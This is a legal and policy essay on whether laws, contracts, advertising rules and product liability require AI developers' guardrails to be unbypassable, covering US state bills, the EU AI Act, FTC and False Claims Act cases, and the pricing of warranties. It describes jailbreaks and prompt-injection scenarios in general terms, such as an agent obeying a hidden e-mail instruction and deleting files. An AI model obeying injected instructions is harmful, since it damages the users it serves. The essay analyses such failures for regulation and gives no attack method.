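These laws do not cover most jailbreaks. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

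The bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably not meet the definition. Amazon's researchers directed the model to find software flaws, so there was human oversight, and the definition covers expert help to a person only for the listed kinds of weapons. Using a jailbroken model to write ransomware would usually fall outside the definition too, if the criminal directed the work throughout.

The definition also excludes information that anyone can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT). Under the state laws, companies therefore cannot excuse their own unsafe models by citing each other's. Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, gives a jailbreak no points for capability gain if a rival's model would provide the same help.

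Finding a jailbreak does not in itself trigger a report to the authorities. New York requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by theft of model weights or loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. If someone discovered a universal jailbreak for weapons advice, told the developer and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it under this rule.

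### "Reasonable assurance" in SB 1047

California's legislators had earlier tried to regulate the safeguards themselves. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, such as enabling a mass-casualty attack. A later draft replaced this wording with "provide reasonable assurance". A developer that could give this assurance was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

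The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, objected that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to give the assurance before training a model but could learn what it was able to do only by training and testing it. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found this order confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption. Under its proposal, developers would still have needed a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

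The committee itself doubted the part of the bill that held the original developer responsible for altered copies of its model until someone had retrained them with nearly a third of the original computing power. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour began to change after training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

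Opponents of California's AI safety bill said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this supposed requirement among the false claims about the bill, because the bill's text stated that the required reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence that a company's accounts contain no major error.

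Brookings is right about the definition, but the critics could have made a better argument from the difference between reasonable care, which concerns what a developer does, and reasonable assurance, which concerns how confident the developer can be afterwards. Because nobody had good tests for what a new model could do, a company could have taken every precaution known to the industry and still lacked the confidence it needed to comply.

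In August 2024, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout SB 1047. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Courts also had long experience with reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. Brookings expected the change to make the law more predictable and the safety work less rigorous. Another amendment removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, which some opponents had said could send developers to prison for honest mistakes. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain.

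The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms. It also prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. To decide whether a developer had been careful enough, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

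Every year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent critical harm. People who sign legal certificates rarely have to estimate how likely the certified measures are to fail. This assessment would have been more useful than an assurance that no bypass existed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the duty of reasonable care. Before SB 53 passed, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million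 to $1 million and added the exception for good-faith statements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### "Appropriate" and "adequate" in the EU's AI Act

European law sets required levels of protection, but only in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a system that screens job applicants may need less protection than one that helps to run a power grid. A general chatbot counts as high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists.

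Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Models like Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra come under Article 55 instead, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must carry out adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines it runs on. The cybersecurity duty mainly concerns theft and tampering, so the duty to mitigate risks is more relevant to jailbreaks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission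 has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule about jailbreaks. Its signatories commit to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example. They must also take into account how they release the model. This matters because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

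The code is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand or how many attempts may succeed. Each company first judges what is sufficient, but the Commission, unlike regulators in California, can disagree. If an expert could break a model's biology safeguards in ten minutes, the Commission could argue that they were not sufficiently robust, even if the developer had followed its own plan exactly. That argument would be much weaker if the evidence were a single jailbreak that took a skilled team two months to find.

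At least one US state bill would give the European rules legal effect there. The bill, in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

### Presumption of conformity

A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a regulator will consider its safeguards appropriate. European product law addresses this through *harmonised standards*. The Commission asks the official standards bodies to write a technical standard for a legal requirement and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements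 the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

Suppose a harmonised standard required makers of high-risk systems to test against eight kinds of attack and allowed an attack success rate of at most 2%. A company that met this limit would not have to prove separately that its level of cybersecurity was appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have to produce evidence. A company could choose another method but would have to justify it.

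The presumption affects the burden of proof, but it doesn't turn a standard into a guarantee. Its value also depends on the standard. prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, disclaims any guarantee against all attacks, so a company that followed it would be presumed to have done enough without having shown that nobody could bypass its system.

Under the AI Act, systems certified under a scheme based on the Cybersecurity Act are also presumed to comply with the requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them. A certificate that a filter always runs could therefore help satisfy the law without covering how often the filter is wrong. Developers of general-purpose models may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only meeting the standard creates a presumption of compliance.

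### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, is worded more strictly than the AI Act. It requires a product to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where the maker's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and their remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027.

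The new rule imposes a duty to achieve a result, but only for known flaws. Infineon's chips contained the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years before anyone reported it. Under the rule, a maker that had tested its chips properly would not have been in breach during those years. After learning of the flaw, it could not have put the same chips on the market if attackers could use the flaw in practice.

The rule would be very demanding if it applied to jailbreaks. A developer usually knows of some narrow bypasses when it releases a model, because its red-teamers have found them. If each one counted as an exploitable vulnerability, the developer could not release the model until it had fixed them all, and fixing one may create another. The rule would also give developers a reason to search less thoroughly for bypasses, although the Act partly counters this by requiring regular security tests.

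There are good arguments that it doesn't apply in this way. The Act covers products, and a model that people use only through a website is generally a service, although remote processing can count as part of a product such as a phone app. It is also doubtful whether getting a forbidden answer counts as a cybersecurity vulnerability if the answer doesn't endanger the product, its data or its other users. An injected instruction that makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger fits the definition of a vulnerability much better.

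### Sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots

Lawmakers have come closest to demanding a guarantee when trying to prevent one kind of output. A 2025 Minnesota bill would prohibit companies from letting anyone use their services to turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. Taken literally, it would put a company in breach if even one user got past its filters, however good they were.

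The European Parliament chose a softer rule in March 2026. It backed a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, with an exemption for systems that have effective safety measures against this use. A measure can be effective even if some people can bypass it.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user the operator knows is a minor. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Any developer can foresee that some teenagers will try jailbreaks, so this standard came close to requiring an unbypassable safeguard. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a complete ban on minors' use of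 such tools.

The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois do not require safeguards to be unbypassable. The bills on deepfakes and children show that legislators are willing to require this when they would accept losing the product. Banning "nudifying" apps does society very little harm, but banning every model that someone could trick into helping with a cyberattack would also remove the tools that people use to repair software.

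### Who should set the level

Under SB 53, companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and choose the safeguards for each. Governments could instead define hazard levels for models and a minimum strength of safeguard for each level. Laboratories that handle microbes already work this way, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms.

A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May would require the state's AI office to adopt, by July 2028, minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The standards would aim to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", so they would still allow some risk. The office would consult developers, academics and others, and review the standards every year. The bill does not define hazard levels, but the office could. For example, it might require safeguards to withstand a team of experts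 for a month if the model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

The main objection is that regulators may be unable to keep such rules up to date. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A yearly review would help, but the month in the example could be far too short within a year if attackers got better automated tools. The office would also need staff who can measure both a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. But a company that sets its own level faces the same technical problems and has a commercial reason to choose a low one.

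Supporters of stricter duties want developers to carry more of the burden. TechEquity, a campaign group quoted in the California committee's analysis of SB 1047, argues that "the burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers" to show that their tools cause no harm. Developers profit from a model and know most about it, while the people it might harm usually have no say in its release. A duty of care lets a company defend itself by showing that it did as much as its rivals, even if the whole industry does too little. A duty to achieve a result removes that defence and gives the company a reason to look for better safeguards.

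This is a strong argument for making developers pay for harm, but a weaker one for requiring them to prevent every bypass. If no developer can meet a requirement, an honest company has to withdraw its product, while a less honest one can sign the certificate and hope nobody finds the flaw. The requirement would also punish companies for running bounties, because every successful tester would produce evidence that the company had breached it. A company could reduce the danger by blocking many more requests, but that would block harmless users too.

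The effect of a legal duty to prevent bypasses would depend largely on the penalty. A profitable developer could treat a fixed fine for each bypass as a business expense and keep selling, but if a court could order the model offline after a single bypass, the duty would amount to a ban. Unless the law graded bypasses by severity, the fine would also be the same for a jailbreak that reveals a textbook exercise as for one that helps someone build a weapon. Making developers pay for the damage their models cause would avoid this problem, if a court could establish which model contributed to the damage and how much.

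## Warranties, advertising claims and liability

A developer can promise in a contract that nobody will bypass its guardrails, even if it cannot prevent every bypass. If somebody does bypass them, the developer has breached the contract and must pay damages. Contract law does not require this promise, but a customer with enough bargaining power can insist on it, and a government can refuse to buy a model without it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes this promise in its standard terms.

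### A promise to pay

A warranty determines who bears a loss. A travel company that promises its customers sunshine or their money back can't control the weather, but it can pay refunds and set its prices to cover them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the 1917 Supreme Court case *Day v. United States* that nobody who makes a contract can be certain of being able to perform it, and that taking that risk is the essence of the contract.

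The impossibility theorems therefore don't void a warranty that guardrails are unbypassable. Suppose the maker of the e-mail filter warrants that no message disclosing the merger will leave the building, and agrees to pay $1 million if one does. When the employee's hint about the Leeds lunch goes out, the maker must pay. A certificate stating that the filter compares every message with a list of terms would still be true.

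A warranty is better evidence of a safeguard's strength when the developer has more money at stake. A developer that risks $1 million per bypass probably believes that bypasses will be rare, while one that only offers to refund a $20 subscription may not.

### Express and implied warranties

In the United States, sales of goods are governed by the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with some variations. Under Minnesota's version, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), a seller creates an *express warranty* by making a promise or factual statement about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A description or sample can also create one. Under *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313* (Public.Law), the seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty,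 but opinion or praise alone isn't enough. "Our guardrails are the best in the industry" is probably praise, but "Nobody can get past our guardrails" is much closer to a statement of fact, so a salesperson who said it could unintentionally bind the company to a warranty.

*Implied warranties* arise even if the seller promises nothing. One is that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Another is that the goods suit a buyer's special need, if the buyer explained it and relied on the seller to choose them, as when a hospital asks a developer to recommend a chatbot for teenage patients. Neither is likely to require perfection, because every model on the market has some bypasses and having a few is normal for the trade.

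Sellers can usually exclude implied warranties by selling goods "as is", but express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a contract promises unbypassable guardrails and also disclaims all warranties, the promise will generally prevail. A spoken promise is harder to enforce, because many contracts state that the written text is the whole agreement.

These rules cover goods, which are roughly things that can be moved, and it is doubtful that they apply to hosted models. Courts have often treated software as goods when the buyer received a copy, but the customer of a hosted model receives only replies, which looks more like a service. The doubt mainly affects the implied warranties, because if a developer promised unbypassable guardrails in a signed contract, a court could enforce that promise under general contract law.

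### Impracticability as a defence

A developer that promised unbypassable safeguards might ask a court to excuse its failure to deliver them because nobody could have kept the promise. Section 2-615 of the UCC offers a defence of this kind. Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, calls it the successor to the older doctrines of impossibility and frustration of purpose. The section excuses late delivery or non-delivery when an event has made performance impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that the event would not happen. But its text, as given in the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, opens with an exception for a seller who has "assumed a greater obligation".

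Courts apply the impossibility defence strictly. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (New York Supreme Court, 1974), a dairy had agreed to supply a school district with milk at a fixed price. When its costs rose by 23% in six months, it asked to be released. The court accepted that impossibility includes "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury or loss", but held the dairy to the contract because the price rise was foreseeable and the district had wanted a fixed price to protect its budget from such rises.

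A developer would have a weaker case than the dairy. A buyer asks for a warranty against bypasses because someone may find one, so the contract can hardly rest on the assumption that nobody will. American law can also excuse a promise that was impossible from the start, but only if the promisor had no reason to know it was impossible. Anthropic could not easily argue that it had no reason to know, because it said in June that full robustness was "probably impossible" for any model.

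Section 2-615 of the UCC would be more useful to a developer that had to withdraw a model, because it also excuses a seller who stops delivery to comply in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. If the UCC applied to hosted models, Anthropic could have relied on that provision when it switched off Fable 5.

### What developers promise their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its models to business customers "as is". Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to make the agreement and that doing so doesn't violate its corporate rules. It disclaims all implied warranties and any promise that the models' answers are accurate or error-free. It excludes liability for lost profits and data, and caps other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $2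 million because of a bypass could recover at most $50,000, and only after showing that Anthropic had breached some duty.

The terms also put part of the risk of a bypass on the customer. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use of the model that violated its usage policy, the customer has to defend the claim and pay any judgment, even if one of the customer's users was responsible. For example, a visitor might jailbreak a shop's chatbot, get instructions for making a dangerous firework and injure a neighbour. If the neighbour sued Anthropic, the shop might have to pay, and the 12-month cap would not limit the amount. The shop would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

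In return, Anthropic agrees to defend customers only against claims that their authorised use of the service infringed someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar indemnity for its models' output, but it lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features. A company would therefore lose its protection against a copyright claim if an employee switched off a filter and then generated a picture of a famous cartoon character. It is less clear whether an employee who deceives a working filter has "ignored" it.

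OpenAI offers its test versions without warranties or indemnities. It also makes users responsible for whatever its personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf, with no exception for an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. In its consumer terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI doesn't warrant that its services will be accurate or uninterrupted.

Such disclaimers are common in software, and there is a reasonable case for them. A supplier that earns $50,000 from a customer can't insure that customer's whole business for that amount. A large buyer may be able to negotiate better terms, since Anthropic's allow amendments that both sides sign.

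### The claim that a system "cannot be fooled"

A contract disclaimer does not protect a company that makes false advertising claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In December 2024, it applied this rule to a company that advertised a safeguard as impossible to fool.

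IntelliVision sold face-recognition software that other companies built into products such as home security systems. Its website said the technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC's *Complaint, In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleged that the company's testing was not sufficient to support this unqualified claim. The complaint does not allege that anyone used a photograph to break in. The FTC did not need to show this, because it was enough that IntelliVision lacked evidence for the claim when it made it. The complaint also challenged the company's claims about accuracy and racial bias.

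IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order, In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* prohibits the company for 20 years from making claims about how well its software detects fakes unless "competent and reliable testing" supports them. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also keep any results that contradict its claims. The order imposes no fine. The commissioners approved the final version 5–0, the FTC reported.

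Even a very good test would not have supported IntelliVision's wording. The maker of a product that passes a FIDO laboratory's 2,100 attempts could truthfully claim that successful fakes stayed below a stated percentage, but not that nobody can fool the product. Jailbreak testing has the same limit, because no finite number of failed attempts can show that the success rate is zero. A developer that advertised unbypassable guardrails would risk an FTC case as soon as it published the claim, even if nobody had yet found a bypass. It could safely advertise that testers had spent 1,700 hours on eight forbidden questions and found one serious bypass, if this was true and the tests were sound.

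The case has limited legal force because no court ruled on it and the order binds only IntelliVision. Still, if Anthropic had responded to the reported demand in June by announcing that nobody could circumvent Fable 5's guardrails, it would have made much the same kind of claim as IntelliVision did.

### False assurances to government buyers

Making such a claim to a government customer is riskier. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

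Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company had sold federal agencies machines with security vulnerabilities for more than seven years and falsely claimed that their software met ISO and NIST standards. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. The department based its case on the vulnerabilities, poor security practices and false statements, and did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine.

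LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave its own security a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors later scored it at −170, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. LOGZONE agreed to pay that amount, half of it restitution, to settle False Claims Act allegations about its cybersecurity. The settlement included no finding of liability. The department has continued to bring such cases, and in September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million over similar allegations, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

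These cases depended largely on whether a company had taken the required measures, which an assessor can check. If a developer told an agency that its guardrails were impossible to circumvent, the statement would be easier to disprove, because a single bypass would be enough. If the developer's own testers had already found one, it would have known the statement was false.

The developer might reply that the agency never believed the claim, since NIST itself had announced in June that no finite set of guardrails could be universally robust. A false statement has to be material to the government's decision to pay, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that paying despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

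The False Claims Act also applies only where public money or property is at stake. It would probably not have covered an assurance that Anthropic gave solely to get the export controls lifted, although knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime under another law.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Many people a bypass might harm have no contract with the developer and have never seen its advertising. They may still have a claim under product liability law. The European Union's new rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes a product may bring it under the new ones.

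Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A recital treats software as a product even when people use it through the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers, so the American doubt about whether software counts as goods doesn't arise.

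A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A bypass therefore does not by itself make a model defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including security requirements and foreseeable uses, which can include some misuse. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, they must also consider its failure to do so. This could apply to a separately sold guard for AI models. Warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe, so a developer could not escape liability just by telling users that its guardrails might fail.

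Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an e-mail, and a family's AI agent obeys it and deletes their only copies of valuable files. If a court finds that the public is entitled to expect agents to resist such attacks, the developer is liable for the loss. The attacker's role doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family. The developer may owe less, or nothing, if the family contributed to the loss, for instance by negligently failing to install a security update.

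The Directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for any professional purpose. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. The company whose merger leaked through the e-mail filter could therefore claim nothing under it.

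It is less clear whether the Directive covers dangerous advice. Under one recital, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of an e-book. A developer could argue that instructions for a weapon are information whether a book or a jailbroken model supplies them. A victim could answer that the defect is in the software that was supposed to withhold the instructions. The victim's argument seems stronger when the developer has presented its safeguards as part of the product, but no court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

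A maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. Showing that the maker itself didn't know about the defect is not enough. If the maker still controls the product after release, as with a hosted model, the test also covers knowledge that becomes accessible during that period, so a developer has to keep up with new research on attacks.

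This *state-of-the-art defence* is narrower than it may sound. About 80 evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw, but that doesn't prove nobody could have found it with the knowledge of the time. Likewise, a developer would struggle to argue that a jailbreak was undiscoverable if an ordinary expert found it in 30 hours with published methods. The defence suits an attack that depends on a scientific discovery made after the harm occurred. Member states can also keep existing laws that deny makers this defence, or pass new ones for specific kinds of product.

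Other provisions help people who lack access to the developer's records. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

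No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. An "as is" clause or a liability cap of 12 months' fees, for example, would therefore not protect a developer against a claim by the family in the example.

### Pricing a guarantee

Insurers can make it easier for a developer to promise a certain level of performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI performance guarantees since 2018. For example, a developer might promise that its fraud detector will miss no more than 2% of fraudulent payments, and the insurer would bear the cost if the detector missed more. The insurer has to estimate how often the system will fail and how much each failure will cost, but it doesn't have to believe that the system is perfect.

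In a hypothetical example, a developer supplies a shop with an AI agent that can issue refunds, and warrants that nobody will trick the agent into paying one that the shop doesn't owe. The agent handles a million conversations a year, including 10,000 fraud attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs $2,000. The developer should expect ten successful frauds and a bill of $20,000 a year, or two cents per conversation. If it charged three cents per conversation for the warranty, it could make a profit even though it expects to breach the warranty ten times a year.

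| Assumptions | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| One attempt in 1,000 succeeds | $20,000 |
| Three in 1,000 succeed, the upper limit after 1,000 failed test attacks | $60,000 |
| One in 1,000 succeeds, and once in 20 years a published jailbreak causes 5,000 extra frauds | $520,000 |
| The same, but the developer pays at most $1 million in any year | $69,000 |

The published jailbreak accounts for most of the cost in the third case. It causes $10 million of losses in one year, which averages $500,000 a year over 20 years. The ordinary bypass rate is therefore a poor guide to the warranty's price, and the developer or insurer has to estimate how likely a widely shared jailbreak is and how quickly the developer would stop it. The cap makes the warranty affordable but leaves the shop with about $9 million of losses in the bad year.

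An insurer usually reduces its risk by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated. This works badly when all the customers use the same model. If 1,000 shops bought the capped warranty at its expected cost, they would together pay $69 million a year, but one published jailbreak could produce claims of $1 billion within a few days. An insurer would probably limit the total it paid for any one jailbreak and require frequent tests like those of AIUC-1.

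An insurer would also need protection against fraud by its own customers. Unlike with earthquake insurance, a shopkeeper could deliberately cause the loss by paying someone to jailbreak the refund agent. The insurer can reduce this risk by making the shop bear part of each loss and by refusing to cover frauds that involve the shop's staff.

A bug bounty such as Anthropic's is somewhat like a small warranty, since the developer commits in advance to paying for certain bypasses. The payment rewards the person who finds a bypass for reporting it early, but it does not compensate anyone the bypass harms.

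Pricing the risk is much less useful when the possible harm is a mass-casualty attack. If a bypass had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But it would take 10,000 years of such payments to cover one attack. If the developer and its insurers could not pay, the victims would bear the remaining loss, and no payment could reverse the deaths. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it limited what plant operators would owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance.
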